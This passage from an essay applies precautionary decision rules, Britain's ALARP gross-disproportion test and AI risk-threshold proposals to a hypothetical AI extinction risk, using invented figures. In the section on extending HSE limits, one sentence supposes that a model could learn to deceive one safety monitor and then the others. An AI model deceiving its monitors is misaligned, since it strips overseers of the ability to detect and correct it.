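### The licensing rule under maximin

In the licensing example everyone knows the probabilities, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply. Suppose instead that nobody knows them, but everyone still agrees that the rule makes extinction somewhat less likely. The worst outcome is extinction either way, but with the rule it comes after spending $100 billion. Maximin therefore gives the legislature no reason to adopt the rule, and if anything a slight reason to reject it.

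Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. This is a serious weakness in a precautionary rule, because most safety measures make disasters rarer without ruling them out. People can die in car crashes with their seat belts on, so maximin gives them no reason to wear one.

A total ban on the most powerful AI models would pass if it removed the danger completely. Its worst outcome would be the loss of whatever benefits AI would have brought. Suppose those benefits are worth at most $100 trillion, or $250,000 for each of the 400 million people. Losing that much would still be much better than extinction.

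Gardiner's second condition is then in doubt, because most people care more than a little about $250,000. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as requiring only that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. The ban could meet that version, but if the gains from AI included cures for fatal diseases, the legislature would be giving up lives as well as money.

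A related rule, minimax regret, treats the licensing rule much better. Regret here means the difference between what an option delivers and what the best available option would have delivered in the same circumstances. The legislature picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a ban isn't available, the regrets are as follows, in trillions of dollars:

| What turns out to be true | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
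|---|---|---|
| AI is safe anyway | 0 | 0.1 |
| The rule prevents extinction | 4,099.9 | 0 |
| Extinction happens either way | 0 | 0.1 |

Under minimax regret, the legislature should clearly adopt the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin because it gives some weight to lost benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Minimax regret also has a defect. It ignores how likely each row of the table is, so the table would be the same if the rule had only a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. The legislature would still have to adopt the rule even if it cost $100 trillion instead of $100 billion.

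### Farber's α rule

Farber considers maximin a blunt tool when precautions are expensive, and recommends a method that also takes the best case into account:

**Score = (α × worst case) + ((1 − α) × best case)**

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. At 1, the method becomes maximin. Farber calls the guide the "α-precautionary principle" and reduces it to three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How pessimistic should we be in balancing them? Politicians and the public can understand these questions, and the official who chooses α has to make that value judgement openly instead of leaving it inside an expert's model.

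Setting the ban's score at zero, the choice to allow AI has a best case of $100 trillion and a worst case of −$4,000 trillion. The ban wins if

**4,000α > 100(1 − α), or α > 100 ÷ 4,100, which is about 2.4%**

Anyone even slightly pessimistic should therefore support the ban. The licensing rule still fails because it adds $100 billion of costs to both the best and worst cases, so it scores $100 billion less than doing nothing for any value of α.

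An α of 2.4% is more pessimistic than it sounds, because α works exactly like a probability when there are only two outcomes. A legislature that sets it at 2.4% acts as if extinction had a 2.4% chance, 24 times the figure in the example. On the known figures, the ban would prevent an expected loss of $4 trillion but give up almost $100 trillion, so it would fail a cost-benefit test. Farber intends the method for cases without known probabilities. But officials would still need a reason to choose 2% or 20%, and it is hard to think of one that isn't also a reason to believe extinction is more or less likely.

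One possible reason is a dislike of unknown odds. In a classic experiment, people can bet on an urn known to be half red and half blue, or on one with unknown proportions. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on, although red and blue can't both have a less than even chance in the unknown urn. Farber thinks this preference may be irrational in a laboratory but more sensible elsewhere. If two models of a danger disagree completely, nobody understands the situation well, and the truth may differ from both.

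*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a different reason, that we should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are sharp. In the original example, a legislature could then give extinction more than its weight of 10 in 10,000. The extra weight would reflect an attitude to risk, so the legislature wouldn't have to exaggerate the danger.

Farber's worked example, however, weighs two models of a danger instead of two outcomes. Each model comes with its own expected harm, and nobody knows which is right. Suppose an optimistic model gives AI no chance of causing extinction and a pessimistic one gives it a chance of 100 in 10,000, of which the licensing rule would remove a tenth. Counting only the deaths, the rule's effects are:

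| | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that the rule prevents | $0 | $4 trillion |
| Cost of the rule | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

The rule now passes if α is above 2.5%. The legislature would also choose the rule if it applied maximin to the models' expected results. The ban fails at every value of α because, even in the pessimistic model, allowing AI brings an expected gain of $99 trillion against an expected loss of $40 trillion.

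So both verdicts reverse depending on whether "worst case" means the worst possible outcome or the highest credible estimate of its probability. The second meaning is more useful for most safety rules because it counts reducing a risk as a benefit. But it requires an upper limit on the probability, which a legislature facing complete uncertainty doesn't have.

Analysts can use more than two models. Farber also recommends Robust Decision Making, a technique from the research organisation RAND. Analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, redesign it and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

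### Between triviality and ruin

One objection to Gardiner's conditions is that they make maximin trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe and lose almost nothing they care about, they obviously should. Sunstein accepts that this is a problem, because governments rarely face such easy choices. Disputed precautions usually impose real costs and risks.

Dropping the condition about gains makes the maximin principle more relevant, but following it can then become ruinously expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities. It faces an equal number of very bad hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. Under maximin, the society should spend heavily to remove each potential catastrophe. It might run out of money after the first and have nothing left to prevent harms that are very likely to happen.

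Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. He says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating the worst case. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, a ban would be silly even though maximin requires it. Regulators can often compare the sizes of gains and losses even when they can't estimate the odds.

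The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks a more familiar method makes Gardiner's principle redundant. People who know nothing about the odds can treat every outcome as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected value. Bognar argues that this method leads to the same choices as Gardiner's principle where the principle applies, and also works where it doesn't. In the AI example, the method is equivalent to setting α at one half, which gives the ban a much higher expected value.

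But if every outcome is assumed to be equally likely, the probability of extinction depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. It is one half if the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but one third if the list is "extinction", "a serious accident" and "no harm". Sunstein calls the assumption essentially arbitrary, since by definition nobody has any reason to believe it.

Economists have also objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin, for example by refusing a near-certainty of great wealth because of a 1 in a million chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that such examples include probabilities, while the rule is meant for cases without them. The objection is stronger when officials know that the probability lies within a range. If they are sure that it is below 0.05%, accepting any sacrifice to remove the risk looks unreasonable again.

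### Catastrophes on both sides

Under what the philosopher Neil Manson called the Catastrophe Principle, the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. Manson objected that a ban could itself lead to catastrophe. For example, a society without advanced AI might fail to develop a vaccine in time to survive an engineered plague. The principle therefore defeats itself, because it forbids both the technology and the ban.

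Another strict rule has the same problem. In 2003, Martin Peterson suggested that decision-makers should reject any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some minimum. In the AI example, this excludes doing nothing and the licensing rule, leaving only the ban. If the ban also carries a tiny chance of extinction, no option is left.

The α rule gives a definite but worrying answer. If both banning AI and allowing it could end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and only their best cases differ, so the rule recommends allowing AI for any α below 1. A single way for the ban to end in extinction, however unlikely, is therefore enough to reverse a recommendation to ban AI that otherwise required an α of only 0.024.

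If threats must be realistic, opponents of an AI ban can't block it by inventing a disaster, such as aliens who attack only planets without AI. But the requirement doesn't settle cases where AI and the disaster it might prevent are both credible threats. Many people take engineered pandemics seriously, for example, for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone then has to judge which threat is more likely and how much AI would help or hurt, which brings probabilities back into the decision.

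Sunstein once objected more broadly that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because action and inaction both carry possible risks to health, safety or the environment. Alan Randall, an economist who defends precaution, replies that most versions cover only severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. His reply is a good one for asbestos, but less reassuring for a technology whose supporters and opponents both talk about saving humanity.

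In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014) avoid this symmetry by treating new actions differently from restraint. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. An AI developer would have to prove safety before going ahead. A 99.9% chance of survival probably wouldn't count as near-certainty, since few people would board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. But this approach works only if restraint is safe. They applied the principle to genetically modified organisms, and Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of when to use maximin.

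### Peterson's proof

In 2006 Peterson published a proof that precautionary principles are inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. In simplified form, his principle is that if two fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should always prefer the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome. The conflict comes from the Archimedean condition, which holds that if the ordinary outcomes get somewhat worse, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome will exactly offset this.

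These two ideas can't both be right. At regulators' prices, the licensing rule's protection is worth $400 billion. If the rule cost exactly that much, a legislature that accepts such trades would be indifferent between having the rule and not having it. The precautionary principle would require the legislature to prefer the rule at that cost, or even at $10 trillion, because the rule makes extinction less likely.

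In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputes three of the proof's premises, including its treatment of uncertainty and its formulation of the principle. The most interesting of the three is the Archimedean condition, the assumption that people can always balance fatal outcomes against ordinary ones. Someone who considers the two incommensurable doesn't accept this assumption, so the proof doesn't show that they contradict themselves. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson points out that Boyer-Kassem does not question the theorem's logical validity.

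The theorem is valid, but supporters of precaution can avoid its conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) reports that philosophers still disagree about what the theorem achieves.

However, Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves similar results for two plausible versions of the principle. These results illustrate how difficult it is to combine precaution with *any* trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. A legislature that refused all such trade-offs would have to keep spending on AI safety until another dollar no longer reduced the danger at all. No government does this for any danger, and one that did would leave its citizens with little to live on.

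### Steel's proportionality

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that a precautionary principle needs limits and builds them into the principle itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version has three parts:

1. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat.
2. A usable rule has to specify a harm, how much evidence of it is enough, and what precaution to take.
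3. These elements must be in proportion to each other, which means that the precaution must be consistent and efficient.

A precaution is consistent if the same rule does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the cheapest precaution that the rule can consistently recommend. To make a rule, officials first choose a safety target and treat missing it as the harm. They then require as little evidence as they can without making the rule contradict itself.

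Suppose the legislature wants to remove any threat of extinction and at first accepts any plausible mechanism as enough evidence of one. AI meets that standard, so under this rule the legislature should ban it. But if the ban could also lead to extinction by a plausible mechanism, such as the missing vaccine, the same rule counts against the ban. The legislature must therefore demand stronger evidence, perhaps experiments showing that AI models can do the dangerous things. If the AI threat meets the higher standard and the vaccine threat does not, the rule supports the ban without also counting against it.

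This answers Manson well because it uses the contradiction to find the right standard of evidence. It may fail if both threats are equally well supported, since no standard would then separate them.

Efficiency then requires the legislature to choose the cheapest measure that meets the target. If a $50 trillion measure removed the danger as completely as the ban, the legislature would have to choose it. The licensing rule costs even less, but it doesn't meet the target because it leaves a 9 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If the target were instead to keep that chance at or below 9 in 10,000, the licensing rule would meet it, and the legislature would have to choose it over the ban.

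The result therefore depends on the target, as it did under the European Commission's requirement that measures be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. Steel's "proportionality" is also narrower than the courts'. Its efficiency requirement resembles their necessity step, and its consistency requirement rules out a precaution whose side effects are as bad as the harm it prevents. Neither requirement shows whether reducing the risk from 10 in 10,000 to zero is worth $100 trillion, which is a question for strict-sense balancing.

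Steel also uses history to answer critics who call the first part empty because everybody already accepts it. He finds a pattern of long delays in responding to emerging dangers, which led to serious and lasting harm. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, he finds that governments often imposed no regulation, or only mild and easily reversed measures such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

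This is reasonable evidence that governments have tended to act too late, but weaker support for a total ban on AI models, which would be neither mild nor cheap.

### Sunstein on artificial intelligence

Sunstein returned to these problems in a 2024 essay with AI as a main example. He asks how likely AI is to produce horrific harm within 50 years, offers 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible answers, and doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing among them. Some economists reply that people's decisions always reveal probabilities, because anyone who chooses to drive instead of fly, for example, is acting on a view about the risks. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds.

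Still, Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation. More often, officials know a range, which may be enough for a break-even analysis. On the invented figures, the ban is worth its cost if the danger is above about 2.4%. A legislature that knew the danger was between 3% and 10% could impose the ban without a more precise estimate, and one that knew it was below 1% could reject it. A range from 1% to 5% would not settle the question.

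For cases that remain open, Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and precaution doesn't require giving up too much. AI clearly meets the first condition if extinction is a realistic possibility, but it is much less clear that it meets the other two. Eliminating the worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, including what Sunstein calls "miracles", and might create new risks.

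Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If we take too many precautions, "so be it". That is easier to accept for the licensing rule, which costs $250 per person, than for a ban that might cost $250,000. Sunstein offers no simple rule for the hardest cases and says that decision theory cannot supply the judgement they require. In the essay's opening note, he calls its final paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

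## A legal test that puts numbers on disproportion

Sunstein accepts too much precaution against catastrophe but doesn't say how much. British safety regulators use rough figures. A firm must take a precaution even if it costs more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Regulators check this with a cost-benefit calculation that they deliberately tilt towards safety.

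### Edwards and the mine roadway

The rule comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a man named Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued his employer, the National Coal Board. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable".

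In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith took those words to require a computation. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the court's further point that the greater the risk, the less weight cost carries. The widow won because the Board had not proved a gross disproportion.

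The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same idea. Anyone whose work creates a danger must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this. The duty applies even if no official has written a rule about the particular danger, whereas under the German duty to protect, deference to the legislature can leave a danger in place.

HSE also calls the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells new staff that they should expect a firm to adopt every measure except those that involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice, and that they are not balancing costs against benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

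### The disproportion factor

Most cases fall between those two. Inspectors usually settle them by looking at established good practice, but a new technology may not have any. HSE then accepts a cost-benefit analysis as one consideration among several. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the formula. A firm may leave out a precaution if

**Costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor**

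With a factor of 1, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10, the firm must take the precaution unless it costs more than ten times its benefit.

The factor rises with the danger that people face before the precaution. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts dangers into three regions, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous sites that HSE has since withdrawn, attached factors to the boundaries. For members of the public, the scheme looks like this:

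| Yearly chance of death | Region | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | None: the firm must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| At 1 in 10,000 | Upper boundary | At least 10 |
| At 1 in a million | Lower boundary | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Good practice is usually enough |

Between the boundaries, inspectors use their judgement. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from similar figures, which HSE gave to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that the judgement should also reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

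### Up to $4 trillion for the licensing rule

Without the licensing rule, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 10,000 a year. That is the upper boundary, so a factor of 10 is the natural choice. The rule's protection is worth $400 billion, so the law would require the rule at any cost up to $4 trillion. At that limit, people would pay $10,000 each for extra safety they value at $1,000. HSE doesn't accept inability to pay as a reason for a firm to leave out a precaution, so developers who couldn't afford the tests would have to stop.

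The British test is less extreme than a factor of 10 suggests, because it places a lower value on preventing a death. HSE put that value at about £1.65 million in 2008, roughly $3 million at the time, which would make the ceiling $1.2 trillion. The test also would not require a total ban on the most powerful models. At $10 million a life, removing the whole danger is worth $4 trillion, so the ceiling for a ban is $40 trillion, well below the $100 trillion in benefits that a ban might give up.

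Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the British test makes required spending depend on the starting level of danger. Suppose the rule took the chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to zero instead of from 10 in 10,000 to 9. It would prevent the same number of expected deaths, but the yearly danger would start at 1 in 100,000, inside the tolerable region, and an inspector might use a factor of only 4 or 5. A country would then have to spend more to reduce a large danger slightly than to eliminate a small one. The test also changes abruptly at the upper limit of the tolerable region. If experts revised the danger from 10 in 10,000 to 11, HSE's framework would in principle rule the activity out unless developers reduced the risk or had exceptional reasons to continue. The withdrawn note warns that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even for industrial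 plants. HSE sensibly describes its limits as guidelines and not rigid benchmarks.

A high factor can also justify a precaution that kills more people than it saves. Suppose the rule delays medicines, and officials count the resulting deaths as a cost of $10 million each. With a factor of 10, the law could require the rule even if it caused 390,000 deaths and prevented only 40,000. The withdrawn note avoids this by subtracting any risk that a precaution transfers to other people from its *benefits*. A rule that prevents 40,000 deaths and causes 30,000 then has a net benefit of $100 billion and a cost ceiling of $1 trillion, and a rule that causes more deaths than it prevents fails whatever the factor. But firms have to consider only the risks they control. A railway company needn't consider whether higher fares would lead passengers to travel by car, which is more dangerous, though HSE says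 it would be proper for the government to do so. The legislature should therefore count the deaths from delayed medicines even if a developer need not.

If the probabilities were unknown, the factor would lower the break-even point, so the rule would be required if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 400,000, instead of 1 in 40,000. The burden of proof might matter more. A developer who has to prove gross disproportion needs some estimate of the danger, so not having one counts against the developer. But HSE first wants a good reason to suspect serious harm, either from empirical evidence or from a plausible account of how it could happen.

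### Fifty deaths and eight billion

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that would kill 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that danger just tolerable after improvements.

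If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all eight billion people would be tolerable only if its probability were below about 1 in 800 billion a year. The risk in the licensing example is 80 million times that limit. The licensing rule would hardly help, and developers would have to stop.

HSE makes no such extension. It applies the 50-death limit directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that the limit may not suit burst dams or crowds in sports stadiums. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, also withdrawn, extended the limit in proportion to other numbers of deaths, but only for chemical sites. Even there, inspectors were not to force firms to reduce a risk solely because it might kill many people at once. HSE accepts that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", but gives no figure for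 them.

Stretching the limit this far would make it too strict. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one death a century, and a proportional extension keeps that average fixed however many people are exposed. That limit is reasonable for a chemical works beside a housing estate but makes little sense for a technology that everyone on Earth might use. HSE puts the risk of death from electricity at around one in a million per person per year, which for eight billion people would be 8,000 deaths a year. Extinction, unlike those deaths, would leave no survivors, so a stricter limit for it makes sense, but nothing in the Canvey Island decision helps to work out how much stricter it should be.

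It is also hard to imagine what evidence could show that a technology met the extended limit. A clean record wouldn't be enough. To be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below 1 in N, you need about 3N years without a disaster. For the extended limit, that means 2.4 trillion years, or about 170 times the age of the universe. Even the ordinary limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years to confirm this way.

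A safety case based on theory may itself be wrong, as Johnson pointed out about the collider. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the case for an AI model's safety contains a serious error, and that if it does, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year. The overall danger is then one in a billion a year, still 800 times the limit. Aircraft engineers can justify very low figures partly by combining the failure rates of separate parts they have tested. Safeguards on an AI model may not fail independently, since a model that learns to deceive one monitor could deceive the others too. AI also has no equivalent of the collider's cosmic-ray evidence, so probably the only convincing way to meet the limit would be to show that a model can't do the dangerous thing. That may be possible for a weak model but gets harder as models improve.

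### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI should have limits like these. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk is unacceptable. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but these could be of either kind.

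Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds concern the harm itself. They describe the British arrangement of an upper limit with a gross disproportion test beneath it as one way to take the cost of safety into account, but they propose no numerical limit or disproportion factor for AI. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, chiefly because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that must stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improve.

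Other industries offer limited help in choosing the number. Their limits on the risk to one person are fairly uniform, largely because regulators copied each other, but their limits for accidents with many deaths vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and a difference in the value of British and Swiss lives is unlikely to explain the gap.

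Whoever sets a limit also has to decide whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten AI companies were each allowed to create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. The AI Futures Project's example of a cap, 1% a month for each company, comes to about 11% a year, more than 1,000 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. The group was looking for a limit that might be feasible in a race, not a risk that people would accept if they had a choice.

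### Why ten?

The obvious objection to the disproportion factor is that nobody has explained it. HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE said only that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested", and that it was still unclear how the factor should rise with the risk.

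The better reason for having *some* factor is fairness, because the mine owner saves money by leaving the roof unsupported while the miner bears the risk. This applies quite well to AI developers, but less well to a legislature that makes the same people pay for the protection and receive it. A weaker reason is that estimates of danger are often wrong, so it is prudent to leave a margin. HSE already asks for cautious estimates, and adding a margin to those counts the same doubt twice. This reason also can't justify a factor in the licensing example, where the probabilities are known.

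Neither reason shows that the factor should be 10. With a factor of 5 the licensing rule's ceiling would be $2 trillion, and with a factor of 50 it would be $20 trillion. Like Farber's α, the factor at least makes the value judgement explicit. The Canvey Island limit shows that elected politicians can take responsibility for such a number.

The test may not last in its present form. In *Baker v Quantum*, a UK Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. HSE (2025) said in June that it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework. Many in the industry told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) that disputes over "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution and added cost and delay. In *Nuclear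 Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's chair, the economist John Fingleton (2025), proposed changing the law. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the new test would be what is "proportionate", based on a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". The prime minister accepted all the review's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years, according to the same law firm's *Unlocking the future*.

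The effect on a rule like the one in the example would depend on what "proportionate" turns out to mean. If a precaution is proportionate only when its benefits at least equal its costs, the factor drops to 1 and the ceiling falls from $4 trillion to $400 billion. If inspectors and judges weigh costs and benefits in words rather than numbers, the test won't set a calculable ceiling.

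## Is balancing indeterminate, and do numbers cure it?

The proposed British reform would replace a rough number with a judgement in words, and many legal theorists distrust such judgements. Some say that judges have no rational standard for weighing one value against another. Others say that the values share no common measure, so nobody could weigh them. Critics also say that the proportionality test's technical vocabulary hides moral choices. Answering one of these complaints well can make another harder to address.

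### No rational standard

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because they lack rational standards. The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink thinks balancing comes down to subjective evaluations. Alexy quotes both and answers them with the case of the satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "cripple".

The magazine, *Titanic*, had called the same officer a "born Murderer" in an earlier issue. A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay the officer 12,000 marks. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the two insults separately. It thought the damages interfered seriously with free expression, since they could make the magazine more timid in future. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke about people's surnames at birth, in which the federal president was a "born Citizen". The harm to the officer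 was therefore moderate at most, and did not justify damages. "Cripple" humiliated him, and that harm was as serious as the interference with free expression, so the magazine had to pay for that word.

Alexy argues that the judges gave reasons for their grades, which anyone can follow and dispute. This fairly answers the charge that judges weigh arbitrarily or without reflection, but it does not show that the reasons lead to only one grade. The licensing rule failed, tied or stood depending on the grades, and a competent lawyer could defend several of them.

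Alexy's arithmetic is harder to defend. Petersen (2020) objects in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* that the three grades only rank burdens. A moderate burden is worse than a light one, but nobody can say it is twice as bad. The values 1, 2 and 4 are therefore arbitrary, and 1, 10 and 15 would give the same ranking.

The choice makes no difference when a court compares one grade directly with another, because "serious" beats "light" on any rising scale. It matters once the formula multiplies. In the cannabis case, a moderate burden faced a serious danger on evidence that counted for half:

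| Values for light, moderate and serious | Burden v protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 v 2 | Tie, so the ban survives |
| 1, 3, 9 | 3 v 4.5 | The ban stands outright |
| 1, 10, 15 | 10 v 7.5 | The ban fails |

Alexy's reason for making the steps grow supports tripling as well as doubling, though he treats the numbers only as illustrations. Petersen concludes that the objection defeats the formula but not balancing itself, which seems right, since judges were balancing long before anyone gave them a formula.

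### Lines and stones

*On Apples and Oranges* notes that the American judge Antonin Scalia, in his concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Bendix Autolite*, compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a stone is heavy. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, similarly objects that proportionality assumes a common metric for conflicting values. Timothy Endicott and Francisco Urbina have developed versions of the same argument.

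Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, as they did with cigarette packets and health. Anyone who denies that this common point of view exists must also deny that lawyers can argue rationally about what a constitution requires, which is hard to defend. But having a common point of view does not guarantee that judges have a scale. Two film critics can argue rationally about which of two films is better without having a unit to measure the difference.

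Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, makes more progress by borrowing a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Two values are strongly incommensurable if neither outweighs the other and they are not equal, so reasoning cannot guide a choice between them. They are weakly incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement but people can still give good reasons for putting one before the other.

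If safety and business freedom were strongly incommensurable, the legislature could make no mistake by choosing either, and Möller argues that a court would have to respect its choice. Courts would then uphold the licensing rule, the refusal to adopt it, or a ban that costs $100 trillion, whichever the legislature chose, so the incommensurability objection would not lead to a better test.

Grégoire Webber, another critic, writes that reason cannot determine a choice between laws when there are several criteria for judging them. Möller points out that almost every policy involves several criteria, so on this view almost any policy would be as good as any other. Few people believe that reason is so limited. A critic who relies on strong incommensurability has to show where it occurs.

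Weak incommensurability is more plausible, and Möller illustrates it with *Hatton*, a case about night flights at Heathrow. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights sided with residents who could not sleep, and its Grand Chamber then sided with the British government. Möller says the government would have won easily on a cost-benefit calculation, because the flights were valuable and the relatively few residents affected could move. He infers that the judges were reasoning about how much noise one may impose on people for an economic advantage. The contrast may be unfair to economists, who would also put a price on lost sleep, but Möller describes well what the judges thought they were doing.

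Another explanation of such cases is that the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that they can be compared although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If the licensing rule and the freedom it restricts were exactly equal in weight, making the rule one dollar cheaper would make it the better choice, but if they are on a par, even making it a billion dollars cheaper might not.

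### Moral choices in neutral words

Tsakyrakis also argues that proportionality is falsely presented as "objective, neutral, and totally extraneous to any moral reasoning". One of his examples is *Otto Preminger Institut*, in which the European Court of Human Rights weighed free expression against the religious feelings of Austria's majority. Austria had banned a film that many Catholics considered blasphemous, although it was to be shown only in a private cinema. Tsakyrakis thinks the court should have given those religious feelings no weight.

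Möller probably agrees about the film, but blames the judges, who could have ruled at the first step of the test that protecting people from a film they need not watch isn't a legitimate aim. He also compares the test with ordinary moral argument in the case of Diane Pretty, who had motor neurone disease and wanted her husband to be allowed to help her die. Someone who had never heard of proportionality would still work through the test's questions, asking which reasons for the prohibition deserve to count, whether abuse was a real danger, whether a doctor's involvement could prevent it, and finally whose interests mattered more.

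Alexy likewise says that his formula does not directly help justify the grades judges put into it. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister defend the formula on similar grounds.

These replies show that the test doesn't have to hide moral choices, but a judge can still use it to hide them by writing "serious" without explaining why.

They also bring back Habermas's complaint. Möller says that it would be disproportionate to kill one person for organs that would save five others. Balancing can reach this result because it can mean taking every relevant consideration into account, including what the state may demand of a person. If balancing covers all sound moral reasoning, it can't be the wrong method, but it also gives a judge little guidance. A judge told to consider everything relevant about the licensing rule still doesn't know whether $100 billion is too much for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in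 the chance of extinction.

### What courts rest their decisions on

Many critics worry less about logic than about power, because an open-ended test might let judges overrule elected legislatures whenever they disagree with them. Petersen examined this for Germany. He went through the Federal Constitutional Court's official reports, picked out the decisions that struck down a statute at the strict-sense stage, and sorted them by the reasons the judges gave. More than 85% fell into at least one of four groups:

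| Ground for striking the statute down | Example |
|---|---|
| The state or someone else should bear the cost | Hesse made publishers give libraries free copies, even of expensive art catalogues with small print runs |
| The law pursues its aim inconsistently | Courts had to announce that a person was legally incapable if the cause was alcoholism or dissipation, which was true of only 10% of such cases |
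| The measure fits its purpose badly | Hoof carers had to learn all of a farrier's techniques, though they could refer a horse to a farrier |
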